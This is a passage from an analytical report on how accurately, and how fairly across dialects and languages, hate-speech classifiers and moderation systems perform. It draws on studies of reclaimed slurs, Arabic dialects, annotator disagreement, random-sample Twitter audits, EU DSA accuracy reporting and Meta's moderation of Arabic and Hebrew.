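Large language models are trained on far more than a few sets of labelled tweets, but they also show bias against African American English. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* reports that language models assigned speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English, without being told anyone's race. Neither using larger models nor training them on human feedback removed the prejudice. These results concern judgments about speakers rather than decisions about whether a post is harmful.

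*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested moderation more directly with 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones. Across eight newer systems and Perspective, agreement with the community's majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, agreement was at or below chance for nearly every system.

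Some of this disagreement arises because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, and WildGuard didn't have that information. WildGuard's developers also built it to check requests to chatbots. The models date from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation, so the newest ones may do better. The smallest Qwen3Guard, a more recent guard model, flagged 52% of reclaimed slurs in Sabadin and colleagues' English test.

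### Arabic dialects

Different classifiers can make opposite mistakes on the same Arabic comments. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each was sexist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. Giving it the annotators' definition of sexism reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Smaller Arabic models fine-tuned on the labels tended instead to miss implicit sexism, including statements that sound kind to women. The two approaches had fairly similar macro F1 scores, so the scores didn't show this difference.

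A classifier trained on one dialect can also miss harm in another. *Content-Localization based System for Analyzing Sentiment and Hate Behaviors* (2023) describes two classifiers, each trained on English hate speech data adapted to one Arabic dialect, Gulf or Levantine. On tweets by Levantine speakers, the Levantine classifier caught 67% of the hate and the Gulf classifier caught 38%. The Arabic cases in the test by Sabadin and colleagues are in the Egyptian dialect. In that test, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 9% in English, although it flagged similar shares of the harmless look-alikes (29% and 26%).

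A dataset named after a dialect group may represent only part of that group. *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports that the main set of labelled Levantine tweets is mostly Lebanese and mentions one Lebanese politician more than 1,000 times. The paper argues that a classifier trained on this set may miss hate in Syrian, Jordanian or Palestinian Arabic and flag harmless posts in those dialects.

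All of this can happen even if the labels are correct. A classifier can fail on Levantine hate because it never learned the vocabulary, and correctly labelled Levantine posts would then help. But mismatched annotators do seem to produce different labels. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) examines 15 datasets and links annotators' agreement to how far a sentence departs from standard Arabic. When Bazaid and Zubiaga first recruited annotators by country of residence alone, some gave markedly different labels from the rest, including one who held another nationality and one who was born and lived outside the region. Bazaid and Zubiaga then required annotators to be nationals who were born in the country and still lived there.

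The benefit of more training data for a dialect is hard to estimate. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, had native speakers write 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects. Their best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.85 in Moroccan and at least 0.95 in the other varieties. Moroccan had more than twice as many training examples as Algerian, which scored 0.95, although the researchers suggest that Moroccan had too few.

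But the Algerian test was much easier. All the harmless Algerian prompts are in the "adult content" category and none of the harmful ones are, so a classifier can get every answer right by recognising the topic. In Moroccan, Syrian and standard Arabic, harmless and harmful prompts share topics such as self-harm and harassment. Syrian and standard Arabic had two to five times as many examples as Moroccan, and both scored 0.96. A shortage of Moroccan data therefore remains a plausible explanation.

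Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, converted statements with human toxicity ratings into 60 language varieties, nine of them Arabic. Three language models rated the statements about as accurately in dialects as in the standard varieties, but accuracy averaged only about 49%. Software produced most of the dialect versions from English or from a standard variety, and every version kept the original statement's rating. The test therefore can't show what happens when a phrase is harmless in one dialect and offensive in another.

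### What a majority vote discards

Most datasets record only one label per post, usually the one chosen by the majority of annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what information this loses in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 English posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the dataset keeps all three labels.

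The annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), every annotator chose "hateful" or "offensive", but they didn't all choose the same one. Muhumuza and colleagues focus on this boundary between the two labels. The other 545 disputed posts matter more to a platform that removes both kinds, because the annotators disagreed about whether those posts were hateful or offensive at all.

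They then trained three versions of the same language model. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from "soft" labels, which record how the annotators' votes split, so a post with two votes for hateful and one for offensive counts as two-thirds hateful. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs to reach a decision.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
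|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, annotators unanimous | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, annotators split | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, split between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, annotators split and majority chose offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive splits | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues describe all three as failed interventions, although training on majority labels is the ordinary practice that the other two are meant to improve. Soft labels did not significantly change accuracy on disputed posts. Separate outputs lowered accuracy on those posts, but the model that used them was less confident when it was wrong.

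They conclude that the problem has to be fixed during annotation, because once a vote settles a disputed label, later training can't recover the disagreement. They propose replacing the distinction between hateful and offensive with a graded scale of harm, and recruiting annotators from the communities that posts target. They didn't test either proposal, so their case rests on the failure of the alternatives.

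That failure is less complete than it looks, because accuracy here means agreement with the majority. A model that had learned a minority's view would lose points for it. When annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator would match the majority only 67% of the time, so it is unreasonable to expect 80% from a model. Averaging the 106 outputs also blends the minority views into a consensus. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and mention "jury learning", in which a developer chooses how much weight each group of annotators gets. They couldn't try it because HateXplain doesn't record who the annotators were.

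### How much each remedy helps

The strongest evidence on recruiting annotators from affected communities comes from a simulation in *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026). It used 501,540 ratings in which 16,221 Americans judged how toxic online comments were and whether a platform should remove them. Chen and Lee drew pools of 20 moderators and let a randomly chosen member who had rated a comment decide whether to remove it. They then measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group was removed.

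The reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12% as the share of men in the moderator pool rose from 10% to 90%. The reduction for Black users was only 10.6% to 13.5% in four realistic pools, including one that matched the US population, but reached nearly 30% when most moderators were Black. When five moderators decided by majority vote instead, Black users remained less protected than white users until about 60% of the pool was Black.

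Part of this effect probably comes from how the basic simulation works, because the person who decides on a comment is also one of the roughly five people whose ratings measure its toxicity. But the pattern persisted when Chen and Lee used a model to estimate the decisions of people who hadn't rated the comment. If it holds in practice, a demographically representative pool of annotators won't be enough, and platforms should send posts in a dialect, or about a community, mainly to annotators who know it. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that this exposes annotators to abuse aimed at their own group, so they call for opt-in participation, fair pay, mental health support, and clear content warnings.

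The simulation measures protection but not wrongful removals. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to want a given comment removed, so having more Black annotators wouldn't necessarily reduce total flags. Black annotators might flag less African American English and more anti-Black abuse, but the simulation doesn't separate the two.

In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, telling annotators a post's dialect took almost no extra work and lowered the share of "could offend someone" ratings by 9 percentage points. Giving models similar information has had mixed results. Zaghouani and colleagues' best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.95 with or without a dialect tag. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, its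 harm scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change worked partly like raising the cutoff for flagging a post. Fuller definitions also improved GPT-4o's performance but worsened Llama 3's.

Telling a capable model who wrote a post can help it judge the post. In Davidson (2025), *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, simulated posts varied in their use of slurs and their author's demographics, and larger models judged them much as 1,854 people did, although some bias remained. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o recognised norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. But Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, found that four open models were far more likely to call an utterance "very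 offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person. With such a model, revealing the author's race would add to the wrongful flags it was meant to prevent. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group doesn't seem to help. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that it made models less confident but brought them no closer to human judgments.

Keeping several labels per post has done little for accuracy. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiments, soft labels brought the fine-tuned models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor separate outputs for each annotator reliably identified which comments were contested. That counts against Muhumuza and colleagues' suggestion to use a model's low confidence to pick out disputed posts for people to review. Individual labels are still worth keeping, because without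 them nobody can check whether annotators from one community consistently disagree with the rest.

### When context doesn't settle the disagreement

Annotators sometimes disagree about a post because they lack information, such as what others wrote in the thread or whether the author belongs to the community that reclaimed a slur. Both the annotators and the classifier need that information to judge the post.

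Other disagreements persist even when annotators have the same facts. Among pairs of HateXplain annotators who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words as the reason for their choice, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of these splits, although three annotators per post are too few to rule it out. Chen and Lee found a difference that is more clearly about values. Women did not rate comments as more toxic than men did, but they were more likely to want the same comments removed.

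More data can help measure this kind of disagreement but can't resolve it. Suppose 40% of a dialect's speakers think a piece of religious advice about women's dress is sexist. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it sexist 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters only about 2% of the time. The larger panel gives a more stable label and a better estimate of the 40%, but the platform still has to decide whether to remove something that 40% of speakers find sexist. Reich's model doesn't cover this case, because in that model every applicant either would or wouldn't repay.

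The check for missing information, in which speakers judge posts with and without the thread, also shows which kind of disagreement a platform has. If annotators still disagree when they can see the thread, the platform needs to write a more specific rule and have them apply it before paying for more labels.

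## Error gaps measured on real social media traffic

Nearly all the error rates so far come from posts that researchers picked by keyword, translated or wrote themselves. To learn how classifiers do on what people actually post, researchers have to draw posts at random and have speakers of the language label them. Hateful posts are so rare that this takes a great many labels.

The largest effort of this kind began with *HateDay*, which Tonneau and colleagues first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. They took all 375 million tweets from one day in September 2022, removed the retweets, and drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages. They drew another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, for 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive (such as insults or swearing that don't attack a group) or neutral, and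 the team used the majority label.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 1.0% in German and 0.3% in Indonesian, and it varied more by country, from 1.7% in India to 0.2% in Kenya. The targets varied too. Attacks over politics made up 66% of the hate in German and none in Arabic, while attacks over religion, mostly on Muslims, made up 41% in India.

### Average precision on random tweets

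Tonneau and colleagues then tested Perspective, up to five popular open classifiers per language or country, and two small general language models. They measured average precision by ranking all the tweets by score, finding the precision among tweets ranked at or above each hateful one, and averaging those figures. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the same as the prevalence of hateful tweets, which here is under 2%.

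| Language | Labelled examples in public datasets | Best average precision, % (with 95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 590,142 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| Arabic | 464,260 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |
| Turkish | 115,408 | 6.5 ± 3.8 |
| German | 60,680 | 19.3 ± 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 43,222 | 14.5 ± 6.9 |
| Spanish | 34,811 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |
| French | 18,071 | 37.7 ± 6.0 |
| Indonesian | 14,306 | 11.1 ± 5.9 |

The five European languages average 23.1%, and the other three average 9.3%. French and Spanish account for most of the difference, since English does no better than Arabic or Indonesian. Among the countries, the best scores were 42.9% in India, 30.9% in Nigeria, 12.3% in the United States and 9.1% in Kenya.

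Average precision across models and samples was 9.4% on the random tweets, but it was far higher on the usual test sets, at 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on the HateCheck test cases. Part of the difference arises because most HateCheck cases are hateful, so even a random ranking would score about 70% there.

In each random sample of tweets, nearly a third of the 50 that the classifiers scored highest were offensive but not hateful. This is a bigger problem in some languages than in others, because Portuguese had 19 offensive tweets for every hateful one and French had only 2.5. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hate or were replies that nobody could judge without the thread. The hateful tweets that the classifiers missed were more often about politics and more often ones the annotators had disagreed on.

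### Dataset size and the match with real targets

Tonneau and colleagues also examined why classifiers do well on some samples and badly on others. Their analysis is the most direct evidence from real traffic on whether more data closes the gaps. Across the twelve samples, the number of labelled examples did not correlate significantly with average precision (r = −0.47, p = 0.127), and the correlation was negative, whereas a shortage of data would produce a positive one.

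Average precision did correlate with how closely the share of public datasets dealing with each kind of target, such as religion or gender, matched that target's share of the actual hate in a sample (r = 0.76, p = 0.003). The researchers suggest that classifiers do badly in English partly because English datasets neglect political hate, a common kind of hate in English, and well in India because the datasets and the hate have similar targets. That would fit the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which adding labels from narrow Hindi and Arabic collections made a classifier worse on other kinds of hate.

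Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only twelve points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.82 to 0.14 for the first and from 0.33 to 0.93 for the second. So a strong tendency for languages with more labels to do better is unlikely, but a weak one is possible. The real uncertainty is larger because the twelve samples aren't independent. For instance, the English and US samples share the same datasets and open classifiers.

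Another problem is that the correlations use the size and targets of public datasets, which describe the best model's training data in only two of the twelve samples. In the other ten, the best model was Perspective, which Google trains on its own collection of comments. A good match in the public data can't have helped Perspective directly, unless Google's data happens to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

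A comparison between languages also doesn't show what would happen if one language got more labeled examples. Performance on Arabic might be even worse with 46,000 examples than it is with 464,000. Experiments that add labels within a language measure this effect better, although most don't test on random posts.

Prevalence could also explain both correlations, since average precision depends on it. For example, a classifier with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.5% in both countries would have a precision of 63% in India and 17% in Kenya.

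### The 2026 follow-up

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau and colleagues expanded the sample to 540,000 tweets. For each language and country, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with popular tweets more likely to be selected. All the tweets come from the same day as the earlier sample, so they can't show whether that day was typical.

The follow-up estimates average prevalence across the eight languages at 0.29%, less than half of the *HateDay* figure, mainly because it uses Twitter's narrower definition of hate, which leaves out attacks on political groups. Without those attacks, the earlier German figure would have been about 0.34%, close to the follow-up's 0.25%.

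The definition can't explain the whole difference, though. Both definitions cover religion, yet in India religious hate alone made up about 0.7% of tweets in the first study, while all hate made up 0.56% in the second. Stricter labelling in the second study probably explains much of the rest, since the lead researcher checked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful.

The next table gives the results for the random samples. The fourth column roughly adjusts for prevalence. It treats each average precision as the precision at a single cutoff, then recalculates that precision as if hate were as rare as it is in English, keeping TPR and FPR the same.

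| Language | Prevalence (hateful tweets) | Best average precision | Adjusted to English prevalence | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% (181) | 31% | 13% | 0.51 |
| Turkish | 0.50% (151) | 2% | 1% | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 0.32% (97) | 28% | 19% | 0.36 |
| Arabic | 0.25% (76) | 8% | 6% | 0.43 |
| German | 0.25% (74) | 12% | 10% | 0.62 |
| English | 0.19% (58) | 11% | 11% | 0.42 |
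| Indonesian | 0.12% (37) | 8% | 12% | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% (32) | 21% | 33% | 0.38 |

English again scores lower than several languages with far fewer labels. Its gap with French mostly disappears after the adjustment, so that gap may reflect how common hate is more than how well the classifier works. The gaps with Spanish and Portuguese remain, though the Portuguese figure is based on only 32 hateful tweets. Indonesian catches up with English, but Arabic and Turkish still score lower. Perspective doesn't officially support Turkish, which probably explains much of the low Turkish score.

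In the follow-up's figures, prevalence predicts average precision moderately well, with a correlation of 0.50 across all twelve samples and 0.77 without Turkish. That is about as strong as the correlation with target match in the first study. Target match may still matter, but twelve samples are too few to separate the two explanations.

The new definition partly tests the first study's explanation for English. If neglect of political hate was the problem, results should improve once political hate no longer counts. Average precision in English stayed at about 10–11% even though prevalence fell by half, which on its own should have cut average precision to about 5%. The ranking therefore probably improved, but English results were still worse than Spanish ones.

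Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain the gaps either. Agreement was highest in Turkish, where the classifiers did worst, and lowest in Spanish, where they did fairly well.

No cutoff in any language gave both high precision and a high TPR. On average, a platform would have to flag the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets to catch half of the hateful ones (a TPR of 50%). Its FPR would be about 3%, but only about one in twenty flagged tweets would be hateful.

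Tonneau and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without giving it any examples. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. Some of its false alarms may have occurred because it was instructed to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones may do better.

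Much of a local classifier's lead on Nigerian tweets may have come from learning a particular definition of hate. In *HateDay*, an open classifier built for Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective, which looked like strong evidence for local data. But the researchers had based their labelling guidelines partly on the ones used for that classifier. In the follow-up, with labels based on Twitter's policy, Perspective was the best model for Nigeria at 5%, so the local classifier can't have scored higher.

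### Testing Reich's prediction

Reich's result predicts that, at a shared cutoff, the language with less hate has a lower TPR and FPR. Average precision can't show whether this is true. The published charts of precision against TPR don't help much either, because although readers can calculate the FPR at each point from the prevalence, the charts don't show which cutoff produced the point.

*HateDay* reports what share of hate a platform would catch if it flagged the same share of tweets in every sample. Flagging the top 10% would catch 70–90% of the hate in most languages and countries but only 40% in Turkish. Because hate is rare, the FPR would be about 9–10% everywhere. This is a fairer comparison than average precision, and it makes the languages other than Turkish look more alike. But flagging an equal share gives each language its own cutoff, which removes the effect Reich describes.

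Tonneau and colleagues deposited the human labels and model scores for all 540,000 tweets in Zenodo, an open research archive. A researcher could use them for a proper test by applying one Perspective cutoff to every language and counting false positives and false negatives.

With 181 hateful tweets in French and 58 in English, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a TPR gap only if the true gap were at least about 21 points. The FPR estimate would be much more precise, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points at a rate of 3%. The researcher would have to check calibration first, since Perspective has scored German too high in the past. Offensive tweets could also raise the FPR in Portuguese, where hate is rare, and hide the pattern.

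The follow-up also estimates a TPR for Twitter's moderation as a whole. Tonneau and colleagues checked which tweets were still up five months after posting, and 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone. The share ranged from 9% in Portuguese to 26% in English, but each language had so few hateful tweets that the difference could easily be chance. These figures are upper limits on the TPR because they include tweets that users deleted themselves.

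Hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable tweets, a difference within the margin of error. For scams, the difference was 29 percentage points. A better Portuguese classifier would have done little for Portuguese speakers unless Twitter had also acted on its scores.

### How to audit a gap

An audit should start with a random sample that includes posts the platform has already removed. Leaving them out excludes the hate that moderation caught and makes the true positive rate look too low. The Twitter record largely avoids this problem because it captured tweets about ten minutes after they were posted.

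Keyword searches are a poor substitute for random sampling, even when the phrases are extreme. Tonneau and colleagues searched a full day's tweets for nine phrases calling for the killing of Jews, Muslims or Black people, and only 5 of the 90 matches were violent hate.

The sample also has to contain enough hateful posts. The 95% margin of error on a TPR is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ number of hateful posts)

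*HateDay* reports 31 hateful tweets for Kenya and 430 for India. If a classifier caught half of them, the 95% margin of error on its true positive rate would be about 18 points in Kenya and 5 in India, so the true rate in Kenya could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. A prevalence of 1.7% implies 340 hateful tweets in India instead of 430, but the margin there would still be about 5 points.

A margin of error of 5 points requires about 384 hateful posts. To find that many at the prevalences reported in the follow-up, an auditor would have to label about 64,000 random tweets in French, 199,000 in English and 360,000 in Portuguese. The rarer hateful posts are in a language, the more tweets an auditor has to label, regardless of how much training data the language has.

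Auditors can save some labelling by sampling more high-scoring posts and then weighting the results to correct for the imbalance. If half of the hate is in the top 3.2% of scores, about 45 in 1,000 posts from that part are hateful, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 from the rest. Auditors then need fewer labels to measure precision. This helps less with the TPR, because the misses are among the low-scoring posts, where hateful posts are still hard to find.

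Because hateful posts are rare, small labelling errors can also greatly lower the measured TPR. Suppose 300 of 100,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 3%. If a single annotator wrongly marks 0.3% of the harmless posts as hateful, about half of the posts labelled hateful will be harmless, and the measured TPR will drop to about 32%. An auditor could mistake careless labelling in one language for a failure of the classifier.

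Having three annotators vote removes nearly all such errors if the errors are independent, but not errors that the annotators share. The *HateDay* annotators were unanimous on 93.4% of tweets, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because nearly all tweets are harmless, so annotators who never noticed any hate would also agree most of the time. In the follow-up, Tonneau and colleagues mixed known hateful posts into each batch of 2,500 tweets and had annotators redo the batch if they missed one.

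The audit should then report TPR and FPR together, at the cutoff the platform uses, and give the FPR to at least one decimal place. If 0.3% of a million posts are hateful, raising the FPR from 0.5% to 1% adds about 5,000 wrongful flags, which is more than the 3,000 hateful posts in the sample.

Finally, the auditor should check calibration in each language by grouping posts into score bands and comparing the share of posts in each band that are truly hateful. A sample with 50 or 60 hateful posts supports about three or four wide bands at most. If posts in the same band are hateful twice as often in one language as in another, the platform has a reason to adjust scores before it buys more labels.

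### Accuracy reports under the EU Digital Services Act

Platforms could do these audits more easily than outsiders, since they have the posts and the scores. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, now requires them to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by each official EU language.

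The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the form for these figures. The form includes accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right), precision and recall (another name for TPR), with separate rows for each type of moderation system. The first reports to use it cover the second half of 2025. They were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

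The form doesn't ask for the FPR, but readers can sometimes work it out. If all three figures come from the same sample, they also determine how common harmful posts were in it:

prevalence = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (TPR × (1 − precision) ÷ precision + 1 − TPR)

For a hypothetical classifier with an accuracy of 93.5%, a precision of 64% and a TPR of 80%, the prevalence of harmful posts works out to 10%, which gives an FPR of 5%. The calculation needs exact figures. When harmful posts are rare, accuracy can easily be 99.75%, and if a platform rounds it to 100%, the calculation is impossible.

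A bigger problem is that platforms may measure different things under the same heading. The European Commission's instructions ask for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". A platform can measure precision from a sample of removed posts, but to measure recall it also needs to know how much harmful content stayed up. It could estimate that from random posts, user reports or an internal test set, and each would give a different number. Platforms must explain their indicators in a free-text column, so readers have to check those explanations before comparing two platforms, or even two languages on one platform.

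The language breakdown is also incomplete. If only the images in a post break the rules, the post doesn't count towards any language's accuracy. The official languages include five of the eight in the Twitter studies. They exclude Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian, as well as the African languages where training data is scarcest, so a platform can comply fully without publishing anything about its errors in Amharic, for example.

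The reports also have more basic faults. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first round of reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Reports can also change after publication. Snap released its report on 27 February and a second version, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), on 1 April.

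The Act also requires platforms to send the EU a record of each moderation decision, but outsiders can't calculate error rates from these records. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million of them for the same six months. The records don't identify the posts, so nobody outside the platform can check whether a decision was right, and they leave out harmful posts that the platform missed.

A small change to the form would fix much of this. For each classifier and language, platforms could publish four counts from a random sample of posts: harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, harmless and flagged, and harmless and left up. Readers could then calculate both error rates, precision and prevalence, with a margin of error for each.

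## Separate cutoffs and human review compared with more data

A platform that finds a gap in TPR between two languages can act on it without collecting more data. The simplest step is to lower the cutoff in the language where the classifier misses more harmful posts. This is over-representation, the alternative to better information under Reich's theorem. The platform can also keep the cutoff and have people review posts whose classification is uncertain.

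### Lowering the cutoff in language B

In the earlier example, 500 of the 100,000 posts in language B are harmful. The classifier scores 150 posts at 90% and 1,825 at 20%, and the platform flags only the posts at 90%. At that cutoff, the TPR is 27% in language B and 45% in language A.

Suppose the platform now either removes some or all of B's posts at 20% without review or has reviewers read them first. The reviewers remove 90% of the harmful posts they read and 2% of the harmless ones.

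| B's posts that scored 20% | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stay up | 135 | 15 | 27% | 0.015% | 90% |
| Platform removes 450 unread | 225 | 375 | 45% | 0.38% | 37.5% |
| Platform removes all 1,825 unread | 500 | 1,475 | 100% | 1.5% | 25% |
| Reviewers read 500 | 225 | 23 | 45% | 0.023% | 91% |
| Reviewers read all 1,825 | 464 | 44 | 93% | 0.044% | 91% |

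Lowering the cutoff to 20% catches all the hate in B, but it also flags four harmless posts for each additional harmful one, because four in five posts with that score are harmless.

Having reviewers read 500 posts gets language B to the same TPR as removing 450 posts unread, with 23 wrongful removals instead of 375. B then accounts for just under 20% of removals in the two languages and exactly 20% of the harmful posts, so it isn't over-represented among removals. Its precision is also slightly higher than A's. In the theorem's terms, human review is a form of affirmative information, because reviewers learn something about each post that the score didn't show.

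This depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they mistook 20% of the harmless posts for harmful ones, they would remove 80 harmless posts instead of 8 from the 500 they read.

### Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew

Meta has tried all of these remedies in Arabic and Hebrew. After violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, it hired the consultancy BSR to review its moderation in the two languages. The review, published in September 2022, found wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages. Wrongful removals were more common in Arabic, relative to the number of speakers in the region, and missed violations were more common in Hebrew.

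Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR blamed Meta's failure to catch harmful Hebrew posts largely on these two problems. A separate cutoff for Hebrew would not have helped, because there were no Hebrew scores to apply it to.

The review suggested that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because they were trained on the decisions of reviewers who didn't know it well. Posts may also have gone to reviewers who spoke other dialects. But some of the difference came from Meta's rules, which restrict praise of organisations that the US government lists as terrorist. One of them, Hamas, governed Gaza, so ordinary political posts there were more likely to break the rules.

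BSR found no intentional bias. It had no data on how common violations were in each country, and Meta had no measure of the violations it missed. The review therefore can't provide a true-positive or false-positive rate for either language, or show how much of the difference came from prevalence.

Meta soon launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, and Meta (2023) listed the recommendation to do so as complete in September. For Arabic, it planned to use software to identify a post's dialect, so that it could send the post to reviewers who understood that dialect.

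The next month, Hamas attacked Israel and hateful comments surged on Instagram. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that managers tightened the automatic filters across the region, then again in the Palestinian territories alone. Meta lowered the cutoff from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for Palestinians, according to a summary in Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*.

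Meanwhile, Meta had acknowledged internally that it wasn't using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it didn't have enough data, according to the same report, as cited in The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). Meta had marked the classifier as complete in September but wasn't using it on those comments in October.

If the scores were calibrated, Meta's cutoffs imply how it weighed the two kinds of error. A cutoff of 80% makes sense if hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing a hostile one. At the 40% cutoff used elsewhere in the region, a miss is one and a half times as bad as hiding a harmless comment, and at the 25% cutoff used for Palestinians, it is three times as bad. Relative to a miss, wrongly hiding a Palestinian's comment therefore counted half as much as wrongly hiding a comment from elsewhere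 in the region. BSR had given reasons to doubt the scores for Palestinian Arabic, so the real balance could be better or worse.

A Meta spokesperson said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company needed a lower cutoff there to match its results elsewhere. Higher prevalence alone doesn't justify a lower cutoff, because a calibrated classifier already gives more high scores where hostile comments are more common. A lower cutoff does make sense if the goal is for readers everywhere to see equally few hostile comments. If 5% of comments in one place are hostile, a TPR of 80% leaves 1% of all comments both hostile and visible. Where 10% are hostile, getting down to 1% takes a TPR of 90%, and the lower cutoff needed to reach it also hides more of the harmless comments there.

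Meta also lowered the cutoffs for its classifier of violent and graphic material, covering posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024), a ruling by the Oversight Board, the external body that hears appeals against Meta's decisions, describes the trade-off as fewer misses when reviewers were scarce but more wrongful removals. The case concerned a video of dead and injured people, including children, outside a hospital in Gaza. Software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence score was high, so the appeal added no information. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Oversight Board took up the case. The lower cutoffs were still in place on 11 December 2023, two months after the attack.

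Meta later confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened moderation of Palestinians' Instagram comments in response to what it called a "spike in hateful content". The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* also quotes internal messages in which an engineer worried about introducing a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta said it had since reversed the wartime changes but didn't say when.

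The dialect routing that BSR recommended started in November 2024, more than two years after the review. Meta (2025) expects it to reduce errors but gives no error rates. In the same update, the company, citing limited resources, dropped plans to track how common antisemitic, Islamophobic and other attacks on particular groups are. Of the eight platforms Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 official EU languages, which do not include Arabic or Hebrew.

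Outside groups say the imbalance persists. Two years after the review, *Israel and Palestine*, a statement from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argued that Meta was still removing too much Palestinian content and too little inflammatory Hebrew content. *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (Kishtwari, 2026) reports on a study of 3,520 complaints submitted to the Palestinian group 7amleh. Complaints can reveal kinds of error that Meta has overlooked, but they can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar posts Meta handled correctly.

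### Equal admission rates without equal information

A separate cutoff changes how a platform uses its scores but adds no information to them. Garg, Li and Monachou (2026) study a similar problem in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, using a model of selective college admissions. The college estimates each applicant's skill from imperfect evidence, such as grades, recommendation letters and test scores. Unlike in Reich's model, skill has the same distribution in both groups of applicants, but the evidence can be biased or noisier for one group.

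If one group's grades are too low on average by a known amount, the college can add that amount back. It generally can't correct for noisier evidence, because it doesn't know which applicants' evidence is misleading.

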